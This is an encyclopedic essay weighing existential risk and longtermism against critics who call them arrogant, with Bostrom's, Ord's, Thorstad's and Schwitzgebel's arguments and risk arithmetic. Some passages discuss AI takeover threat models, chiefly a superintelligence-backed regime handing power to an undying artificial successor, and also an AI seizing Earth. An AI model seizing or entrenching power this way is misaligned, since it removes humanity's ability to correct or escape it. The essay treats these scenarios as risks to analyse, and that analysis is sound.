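# Existential risk from human technology and the charge of arrogance

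## What existential risk is and what critics mean by arrogance

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid impact could cause either. Among possible human causes, researchers most often discuss nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. Writers have imagined human extinction since the early nineteenth century, and scientists warned of it after the invention of the atomic bomb. Existential risk became a distinct academic field only in the early 2000s, with research centres at Oxford and later at Cambridge. Many people in the field think that choices made this century could decide whether humanity has a long future.

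Some critics call it arrogant to worry about the end of humanity, or about lives millions of years from now. They think people who do so overestimate what humans can do, how much the present matters, or how much anyone can know. Defenders usually answer that dismissing the danger takes confidence too. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "existential risk" and "arrogance" each have several meanings.

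### Bostrom's definition

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a danger threatens, whether one person, a local group, or everyone. Intensity is how badly it would affect each of them. The harm is either endurable, which people can recover from, or terminal, which kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, a genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

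A world war fought with conventional weapons would not count as an existential risk, and neither would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable" but added that this does not mean acceptable. He also wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", meaning that none of them had changed the long-term fate of the species. Such language helps explain why critics call the field arrogant.

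Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction. He named four kinds of existential disaster, borrowing from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is a sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly and permanently loses nearly everything of value.

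Most people would call a "bang" in Bostrom's 2002 scheme a catastrophe, but a "crunch" is more contentious. If humans lived comfortably for another million years but could never become anything other than human, the scheme would class this as an existential disaster. Someone who sees nothing disastrous in it disagrees with Bostrom about what humanity's potential consists of. That disagreement does not bear on extinction risk, the narrower risk that no humans survive.

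Risks can also be divided into natural ones, such as asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes, and anthropogenic ones, which come from human activity. Bostrom argued that, apart from an extremely rare impact big enough to destroy the species, humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, and certainly none that it could have done anything about. Nearly all the dangers he expected in the twenty-first century were anthropogenic. In 2002 he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of possible bangs, above nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered virus, though he offered the ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Scientists can use smaller past asteroid impacts to help estimate how often large ones occur, but most of the serious anthropogenic risks have no precedent,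 as Bostrom pointed out.

Bostrom calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk. Some people worried at the time that the blast might start a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because the people deciding had only the knowledge of their time, and on that knowledge the probability was above zero. Risk in his sense therefore depends partly on what people don't know, so a critic cannot refute it just by saying that the disaster may turn out to be physically impossible. This standard is easy to meet. Bostrom says nuclear war qualifies as an existential risk so long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it, and many other things qualify on the same terms. Any decision about a risk should depend on how large the probability is and whether anyone can change it.

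### Fearing extinction without being a longtermist

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the long-run future is the most important consideration in the choices to which it applies. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularized the idea. How much longtermism demands depends on how many choices it applies to. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad describes it as the claim that in "a large class of decision situations", the best thing to do is whatever is best for the long-term future. He suspects that this class is smaller than many longtermists suppose.

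A person can fear human extinction without accepting longtermism. Extinction next year would kill more than eight billion people, including everyone's children, so even someone who gives no weight to people not yet born has strong reason to want to prevent it. A longtermist, by contrast, may care more about dangers that leave everybody alive, such as value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future indefinitely.

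Many of the critics attack longtermism rather than the fear of extinction. In Mapping Ignorance's *The brief life of longtermism (1)*, the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla says that almost everyone already agrees it is good to think long term, and he has no objection to leaving a livable planet to one's grandchildren. He objects to longtermism because the people of the distant future do not exist. He argues that preventing someone from being conceived is nothing like killing a living person, since otherwise we would have to treat people who decide against having children as criminals. He concludes that we may reasonably care very little whether humanity survives for another million years. The argument has some force against the claim that extinction is bad because of the lives it would prevent, but it gives no reason to care less about the lives that extinction would end.

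Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics, makes a similar distinction in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres agrees that society is dangerously myopic and ought to care about future generations, but argues that longtermism goes far beyond that, to the idea that what matters most is for intelligent life from Earth to fulfil its potential in the cosmos. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* also treats human survival as well worth wanting, since it accuses MacAskill's followers of not caring about the future at all, or at least not about one in which humans survive and flourish within an ecosystem that can sustain them.

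Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, is perhaps the clearest case. "I accept much of Ord's practical advice," he wrote in an essay against longtermism that *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and tries to rebut. He objected only to justifying Ord's caution by what might happen a million years from now. He did not think Ord had exaggerated the danger, and he is more pessimistic about human survival than many of the people he criticizes. One of his reasons for doubting that humanity has a million-year future was that technologically capable generations may each face an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century or more. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is practically zero.

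### The charge in its authors' words

In the second half of his essay, *The brief life of longtermism (& 2)*, published by Mapping Ignorance on 6 October 2025, Zamora Bonilla accuses longtermists of "a kind of intellectual arrogance (what the ancient Greeks called hubris)". Zamora Bonilla, a professor of philosophy of science at the Spanish distance-learning university UNED, says they imagine they can steer the evolution of the species from "some sort of central console in the basements of Oxford". He calls them a handful of "armchair engineers of history". He argues that plans reaching only a few months or years ahead already take great effort and often fail, and that nobody can have the faintest idea what will follow from our actions over thousands or millions of years.

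MacAskill's book acknowledges deep uncertainty and advises readers to keep options open, learn more and avoid doing harm. Zamora Bonilla is therefore somewhat unfair to present him as believing that people today can make the very distant future better "with considerable certainty". Still, anyone who makes the long-run future a moral priority has to believe that people now can improve it to some degree, and Zamora Bonilla denies that they can.

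Schwitzgebel (2025) makes a gentler version of the charge in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, which argues that the effects of present actions wash out long before a billion years have passed. He calls Ord's picture of humanity at a precipice, with billions of years of flourishing on one side and extinction on the other, "a tempting, almost romantic vision of our importance", and admits that he feels drawn to it himself. He criticizes the temptation, which he thinks has led intelligent people to trust a tower of loosely plausible guesses.

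The two philosophers are not making quite the same complaint, and other critics make others again. Altogether the charge of arrogance contains five claims about people who worry about existential risk:

- They overrate human power, because they suppose that people are able to destroy their own species, or to guarantee its survival.
- They overrate the present time, and take their own century for the one on which all the others depend.
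- They overrate foresight, since nobody can tell how an act done today will turn out after thousands or millions of years.
- They overrate numerical estimates, and treat guesses about events that have never happened as though someone had measured them.
- They overrate their own authority when a small group of academics and donors presumes to speak for humanity about what its future should be.

Zamora Bonilla's joke about the console is mostly about foresight and partly about human power. His complaint that longtermists hope to entrench the "right" moral values, by which he says they mean MacAskill's, is about authority. Bostrom's paper gives that complaint some support, since it maintains that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. Money adds to the suspicion, because groups affiliated with effective altruism, the philanthropic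 movement that longtermism grew out of, came to direct more than four hundred million dollars a year, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*.

A critic may hold one of these claims and reject another, and some of them conflict. A critic who agrees with Schwitzgebel that a technological civilization might run a 1-in-100 risk of destroying itself every century accepts that humans have the power to end humanity, and so cannot also call the fear of self-destruction an inflated view of human strength. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. The poor record of long-range forecasting is not evidence about what a nuclear arsenal can do, and proof that humans could kill everyone would not show that they are likely to.

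### Arrogance and overconfidence

Arrogance is a fault of character that leads people to overrate themselves and underrate others. Overconfidence is the error of holding a belief more firmly than the evidence or one's own record warrants. Either can occur without the other, as when a timid student is wrongly certain of an answer or a conceited surgeon is right about a diagnosis. So a researcher's vanity is poor evidence about the chance of a pandemic. The distinction matters because people can measure overconfidence, within limits, mostly with tools from probability theory.

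Suppose 1,200 villagers live below a dam. Judging from similar dams, they think there is 1 chance in 100 that theirs is unsound. If it is unsound, it will burst this spring and kill them all. That 1 in 100 is their prior, the probability they give to a claim before they consider a particular piece of evidence. Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Here, 1 chance in 100 of losing 1,200 lives and 99 chances in 100 of losing none give an expected loss of 12 lives. The villagers can weigh that figure against the cost of strengthening the wall, though it does not predict the number of deaths, which will be either 1,200 or zero.

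Now an alarm goes off at the dam. Such alarms go off at 90% of unsound dams and, falsely, at 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 similar dams, 10 would be unsound, and 9 of those would set off the alarm. Of the 990 sound dams, 99 would also set it off. Of these 108 alarms, 9 would be genuine, so the probability that this dam is unsound has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12. This is Bayesian updating, in which a person revises a prior according to how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The expected loss is now 100 lives, although the dam is still very probably sound.

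A neighbour who started from a prior of 1 in 10,000 hears the same alarm, updates correctly, and arrives at about 1 in 1,100. The two agree about the evidence but started from different priors. Disagreements about existential risk are often like this, and it is hard to say which side is arrogant when both have updated correctly. The exception is someone who starts from exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence can change that prior. Bostrom cites a report that the mathematician John von Neumann thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Someone who calls human extinction impossible makes the same mistake in the other direction.

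The arithmetic of the dam also shows what longtermism adds to the ordinary fear of extinction. A 1-in-1,000 chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of eight million lives, even without counting future people. Longtermists add the people who would otherwise have lived later, perhaps trillions of them, and with numbers that large even a tiny change in probability can outweigh everything else. Zamora Bonilla uses the same concept, which he calls expected utility, but concludes that over such long periods all our current decisions have exactly the same expected utility. Being unable to tell which decision has the higher expected utility is not enough to show that they are equal.

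We can judge whether to trust a person's probabilities by checking their calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 90% of the time when she says she is 90% confident. If she got only 60 of 100 predictions right at that confidence, she is overconfident, and anyone who knows her record should read her next "90%" as something closer to 60%. The same test applies whether she predicts disaster or safety.

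Calibration can be judged only over many predictions. President Kennedy, according to another report that Bostrom cites, once put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The fact that no such war happened does not prove him wrong, since an event with those odds fails to happen at least half of the time. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check them. Bostrom notes that it would be foolish to bet on extinction, since the winner could never collect. The most anyone can do is look at how forecasters have performed on other questions and argue about how far that record applies to extinction.

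## The case that choices made now can foreclose the long-run future

The longtermist argument has four steps. First, extinction is irreversible, because it would leave nobody to rebuild. Second, if humanity avoids it, the future could be very long and contain far more people than have lived so far. Third, the lives of those people matter morally, even though none of them exists yet. Fourth, some choices that people can make now change the odds of extinction. Someone who accepts all four steps has reason to count those choices among the most important that anyone faces. The argument gives people alive now this importance because they come before everyone who might follow, and it doesn't require them to be wiser or better than anyone else.

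### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. But he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

If we count only the dead, most people are right. In today's world of about eight billion people, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion and the larger one only 80 million more. But Parfit was counting what could come afterwards. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The smaller war would leave survivors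 who could continue that history.

Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would mourn the happiness that never came about. People who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the loss of achievements greater than any so far. This second reason partly answers Zamora Bonilla's objection that nobody harms a person by failing to conceive them, because a reader can accept that and still think it terrible for all science and art to stop.

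Parfit assumed that the surviving 1% would recover. If they could not, the smaller war would foreclose the future as well. He also compared the outcomes without giving any probabilities. A billion habitable years is the most humans could have on Earth, and they might be very unlikely to get anywhere near it.

### From the precipice to strong longtermism

People have mostly learned to deal with disasters by suffering them. They built fire brigades, sewers and seat belts after fires, epidemics and car crashes. Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks, because there would be no chance to recover from the first mistake. Societies would have to foresee new dangers and pay to prevent them without having seen one happen.

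Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about this problem. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he agreed with Bostrom that the atomic bomb opened a new era of danger, and said that human power has grown much faster than human wisdom. Ord compares this era to a narrow ledge above a steep drop, which he believes is the most dangerous part of humanity's journey. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and expects the danger to last a few centuries at most. If humanity survives them, he thinks it could last another million years, like a typical species, or much longer.

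Ord admits that reasoning without trial and error has its own dangers. Nobody can run repeated trials of the end of the world, so he relies on what he calls evidential probabilities, which people must infer from the evidence they have. He told Fitch that this kind of conjecture is less certain and that people who rely on it risk overreacting. Institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and damage humanity's potential in a different way without noticing.

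Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the argument precise in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Their thesis covers what they consider the most important decisions people face, which are how a society or an individual should spend money and which career a person should choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after roughly the next hundred years.

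Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of an action often fade, but they point to what they call persistent states, conditions in which the world tends to stay for an extremely long time once it has entered them. Human extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. They also count humanity's survival as a persistent state. If both states last, an action that makes one of them slightly more likely has effects that last just as long.

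They then compare costs. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they multiply a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe by the expected number of people to come, for which they use three estimates. The smallest, 10^14, is ten billion people per century for 10,000 centuries, all on Earth. The larger two give some weight to space settlement, and the largest also to conscious digital minds.

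| Spending | Lives per $100 if 10^14 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey (NASA's Spaceguard, to 2012) | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Safety and policy work on superintelligent AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate, the asteroid survey does twice as well as bednets, and pandemic spending does slightly worse than bednets. Only the work on AI does far better, and its figure has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume that the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 in 100 such catastrophes.

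Even if no present project did more good than bednets, they add, a society could pay for research to find one that would, or save money until one appeared. A critic would have to show that nobody can affect the far future now and that nobody is likely to learn how. They do not know whether strong longtermism would still be true in a world that already took the problem seriously, for instance by spending 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

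### How much future people count

Ord told Fitch that people still to come "don't count any less than we do". Schwitzgebel (2022) disagreed in *Against Longtermism*, which he posted after finishing Ord's *The Precipice*. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, and the two continued the argument in the comments.

Schwitzgebel compares his view to Confucian ethics, in which a person ought to care most about close family and less about people further away. He cares intensely about his children, somewhat about their possible grandchildren, and only dimly about descendants a thousand generations on. Ord argued against discounting lives merely because they come later. If lives are discounted at a constant yearly rate, one death in 6,000 years could matter more than a billion deaths in 9,000 years. Schwitzgebel thinks he avoids this problem because he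 cares about particular people and societies, regardless of when they exist.

Chappell called this an important point but doubted that reasonable partiality could ever outweigh the whole future. He asked readers to imagine that people could enjoy two centuries of luxury by burning all the planet's fossil fuels, leaving everyone after them to live hard lives in a ruined world. That would plainly be wrong. Schwitzgebel agreed that discounting the future so steeply went too far, but said that refusing any discount at all was also extreme.

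Chappell's example shows that distance in time is no excuse for ruining people's lives, but it doesn't settle what is wrong with extinction. In the example, there will be people after the two centuries whatever anyone does, and the choice affects how well they live. Extinction would mean that those people never existed. Someone who thinks we have strong duties to future people might still deny that we have a duty to ensure that future people exist.

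### Losing the future without dying out

Value lock-in doesn't raise this difficulty, because the people who suffer from it exist. Ord described two ways humanity could survive but lose its future. In the first, a catastrophe destroys civilization and damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. Only the second, which he calls "a world in chains", is value lock-in. In it, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and nobody can ever escape it.

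Greaves and MacAskill describe how such a regime might last. Suppose an authoritarian country is the first to build artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task, and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force stops rebellions before they begin, and an AI army removes the danger of a coup. Before he dies, the ruler hands power to an artificial successor that shares his goals. He might program those goals directly, have the system learn them from his speech and behaviour, or have his brain scanned and copied. The successor does not age and can copy itself, so it could rule for as long as civilization lasts.

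Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or subjects revolted. This scenario removes each of those causes. The scenario also depends on the successor keeping the same goals for thousands of years. Software can copy itself, so a software ruler might outlive its hardware, but this does not show that its goals would stay the same as it is copied and changed.

Lock-in of this kind need not reduce the number of future people. A ruler who wanted grand temples or loyal followers might settle other planets and fill them with people. Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether future people exist can still care a great deal about how they would live under that ruler.

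### What the arithmetic requires

The size of the benefits that Greaves and MacAskill calculate depends on humanity lasting a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) asked whether that is compatible with the high risks that many longtermists believe in. He used a simple model from Ord (2014), one of the field's own defenders. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord had found that on this model the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming.

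Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving both this century and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r removes the first term of the series, so (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r). Rearranging gives

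V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and all the later ones, which by the same formula are worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain is

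fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than v.

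Half a century of life for the whole of humanity is an enormous benefit and well worth paying for, but it isn't large enough to make every tiny reduction in risk more important than helping the poor. A project that cut this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth a trillionth of a century, or about a hundredth of one life if ten billion people live in a century. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

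He also tried assumptions more favourable to longtermism. Halving a 20% risk in every century, rather than only in this one, would gain 5v. If the second century from now were twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on, halving this century's risk alone would gain 2.5v. The gain would be 22.5v if value grew with the square of the number of centuries, and about 300v if it grew with the cube. Value might grow with the cube if people settled planets in every direction at a steady speed, but the model assumes they start immediately. In all these versions, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is lower, so a higher estimate of the risk makes an astronomical value harder to reach.

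Ord has a partial answer. *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he told an interviewer reducing the risk is worthwhile whether it is high or low. If the risk is low, the future is worth more, and if it is high, other people are probably neglecting the work, and a small effort will go further. This is compatible with Thorstad's result, because f × v is the value of a given cut in risk and doesn't include the effort needed to achieve it. But a cut worth half a century does not become astronomically valuable because it takes less effort.

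Reducing extinction risk now could be worth far more if the risk falls after this century. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that extinction risk is unusually high now and will drop to a low level if humanity survives. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth an expected 10,000v, made up of v for this century and 9,999v for the rest. Halving the 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, which is a gain of 1,000v. That is two thousand times the gain if the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

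The result depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk falls afterward. The table shows the gain from halving this century's risk, as a multiple of v, calculated with Thorstad's formula and assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
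| 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 410 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces that risk every day this year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly be dead by the end of the year, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

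Even the smallest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, 10^14 future people, belongs with the bottom row of the table. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity could expect to survive about 100 centuries, with about a trillion future people. The asteroid survey would then save about 0.0005 lives per $100, a fiftieth of what bednets save. Their figure for work on AI would drop to about one life per $100, still forty times as many as bednets. If the future doesn't become much safer, their comparison depends mainly on the AI figure, which has the least evidence behind it. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading estimates also contain three common mistakes, and that correcting them substantially lowers the estimated value of reducing existential risk.

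### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Some people expect the risk to fall as humanity settles space. Sagan thought that any civilization that wanted to survive would have to leave its planet, and Elon Musk gives survival as a main reason for going to Mars. Settling a second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. Thorstad accepts this, but points out that people who fear for humanity this century are mostly afraid of engineered pathogens and AI. People could carry a pathogen to Mars, and he doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against an AI that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, since they might have years of warning, but he doesn't expect them for many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20%, humanity would almost certainly be gone by then.

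Ord puts more hope in wisdom and better institutions. He compares humanity to a young person who has yet to learn prudence and patience, and suggests reserving seats in parliaments for representatives of future generations. Thorstad finds these ideas lacking in detail. To get from 20% to 0.01%, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000. He reckons that a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as a country with 5% of the world's people, since that country already has a twentieth of humanity to protect. For India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be below seven. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

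The comparison between 20 and 2,000 is not quite fair. Thorstad's figure of 20 is how many times more reason a government would have to care about the risk, and a government that cared 20 times as much might adopt a measure that cut the risk by a much larger factor. A treaty that two rivals narrowly reject today could remove most of a danger if they wanted it slightly more. But this shows only that a large fall in risk is possible, and Ord needs a reason to think it likely.

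Thorstad rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, producing consumer goods raises the risk of extinction and work on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, further purchases add less to their wellbeing, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that made the best use of its workers and researchers would therefore move more and more of them into safety. Under some conditions, it would move them fast enough to push the risk towards zero.

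Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. He also objects that countries don't spend on safety as the model requires, because each would rather let the others pay for a benefit that everyone shares. This last objection seems to me the strongest, because longtermists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on existential risk.

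Advanced technology might also end the danger directly. Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilization under the control of a single power able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument but sets it aside as too difficult for one paper. The omission is a serious gap, because this is one of the few proposals under which the risk might fall within a century or two. However, a power strong enough to stop anyone from ever building a doomsday weapon might also be strong enough to impose its own values for ever, which could create what Ord calls a "world in chains".

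Thorstad concludes that nobody has yet made a good case for the time of perils hypothesis. He has not shown that the risk will stay high, and he doesn't claim to have.

### A million years at 1% per century

In *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel expects the danger from human technology to continue or grow, because better technology will put the means of mass destruction into more hands, including those of small groups. He also doesn't expect people to become permanently cautious, because groups that take risks for short-term gain will often do better than those that sacrifice for the distant future, and may flourish for a long time before their luck runs out. Even a very cooperative humanity could come to depend on a single system whose failure would kill everyone.

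If the risk is 1% per century, as he suggests, the chance of surviving for a million years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to be below about 0.007% per century.

Chappell called this "excessively pessimistic". He suggested that people might spread out among the stars, so that no single disaster could reach them all, or that a friendly AI might protect everyone from grave harm. He added that any non-trivial chance of long survival is enough to start the expected-value argument.

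His point holds mathematically. Suppose someone is 99% sure the risk will always be 1% per century, and gives only a 1% chance to its being 0.01%. At the lower risk, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The overall chance is therefore about 1 in 270, and nearly all of it comes from the lower-risk possibility. A comment under *The discount rate is not zero*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the same point with a result from the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates, because the high-risk futures end early. Schwitzgebel can rule out a million-year future only if he is almost certain that lasting safety is impossible.

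One of his readers, Drake Thomas, objected that Schwitzgebel was himself overconfident, since he could hardly be so certain while arguing that nobody can see far into the future. But a small chance of safety also makes the benefit smaller. Someone who gives the table's most favourable version of the time of perils a 1% chance should value halving a 20% risk at about 10v. That is about twenty times the gain with no later fall in risk, and a hundredth of the gain if the fall were certain. To get back to astronomical numbers, a longtermist has to appeal to even safer and longer futures, and the argument then depends on small chances of enormous benefits.

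In the comments, Schwitzgebel conceded that it might be reasonable to assign a 1% chance to risk becoming permanently low, most likely through dispersal among the stars. He thought the absence of any sign of alien civilizations was some evidence against this, since it might mean that technological species tend to destroy themselves. But he agreed that his argument from the 1% risk probably wasn't enough without his claim that nobody knows which present actions would be good for the distant future.

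To illustrate that claim, Schwitzgebel had suggested that a nuclear war that nearly destroyed humanity might be the best thing for its long-term survival, because it would delay more dangerous technologies and teach the survivors a fearsome lesson. He was not recommending one, and thought the harm to people now and to their grandchildren was reason enough to avoid it. In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Chappell answered that if such a war were the only way to save humanity, that would change whether it was wrong, but he found the idea incredible. He argued that people had not learned to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic even after two years of living through one, and that civilization might never recover from the war.

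Chappell thought it reasonable to assume, unless someone shows otherwise, that more knowledge, wealth and education will help humanity in the long run. Schwitzgebel asked whether existential risk wasn't higher in the twenty-first century than in the seventeenth precisely because people can do more. Chappell granted that particular technologies bring new dangers and said people should judge those case by case, but he saw no reason to think that improving health and reducing poverty would do harm in the long run. In a postscript, Schwitzgebel wrote that he was "still waffling" about his argument from the 1% risk and might take back what he had conceded.

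## Whether humans have the power to end humanity

Some critics think it is arrogant to suppose that humans could destroy their own species. Religious critics trust God to prevent it, while secular critics think that nature, or humanity itself, is too resilient.

James Inhofe, a senator from Oklahoma, gave a well-known version of the religious argument when explaining why he rejected climate science. "God's still up there," he said on a Christian radio programme in 2012, as The New Republic reported in *Evangelical James Inhofe Says Only God Can Cause Climate Change*. He found it outrageous that people had the "arrogance" to think they could change what God was doing in the climate. He relied on Genesis 8:22, which promises that summer and winter will continue as long as the earth remains. In a book quoted in HuffPost's *Senator Who Cited Snowball In Climate Change Debate Cites Scripture*,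 he complained that alarmists forget this promise.

Inhofe was talking about the climate, but his reasoning extends easily to extinction, since people too weak to change the climate could hardly end the human race. He was wrong about the climate, because human activity is raising global temperatures at an unprecedented pace, as Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is. The theological claim is harder to test, because a believer can always hold that God would step in before the last people died. But that is a belief about what God will allow, and someone who holds it can consistently think that humans are able to build a weapon that would kill everyone.

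For most of history, few people would have found Inhofe's confidence strange. The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that human extinction was hardly thinkable before the modern era. Many religions foretold the end of the world, but in their stories the end had a purpose, and God's justice outlasted the earth. Extinction would mean that humans disappeared and nothing made up for the loss. Moynihan thinks people overlooked this possibility partly because they believed the way the world worked would prevent it. Many assumed that no kind of creature ever died out completely. This became hard to believe around 1800, after the French naturalist Georges Cuvier showed that some fossil bones belonged to large animals that no longer existed. Scientists now think that over 99% of all species that have ever existed are extinct (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, *An upper bound for the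 background rate of human extinction*, 2019).

### How hard it is to kill everyone

The secular argument starts from the fact that humans are unusual animals. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet" for AI to wipe them out. The same could be said of any other threat. To end humanity, a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and do so before anyone found an answer to it.

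This argument is about extinction, which is much harder to cause than mass death or collapse. In mass death, an enormous number of people die but their societies carry on. In a collapse, governments, trade and food supplies fail across much of the world, perhaps for generations. Extinction means that nobody survives. Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 were enough, a disaster could kill all but one person in every two million without causing extinction.

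History gives the argument some support. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, but the survivors' descendants are alive today. Scientists once believed that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests it did not.

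### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humanity's long survival is also evidence of how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the total risk. They did not list asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards one by one, since any list might leave something out.

If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is e^(−14.3), or slightly less than one in a million. Either humans have been extremely lucky or the natural risk is lower than that. The calculation gives the probability that humans would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 14,000. Finding the probability that the risk is that high would also require a prior.

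If the risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had a 1-in-10 chance of surviving this long, which is unlikely but plausible. The researchers therefore call it almost certain that the risk is below 1 in 14,000, and only likely that it is below 1 in 87,000. Their limits become ten times stricter if they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the 81 years since the first atomic explosion.

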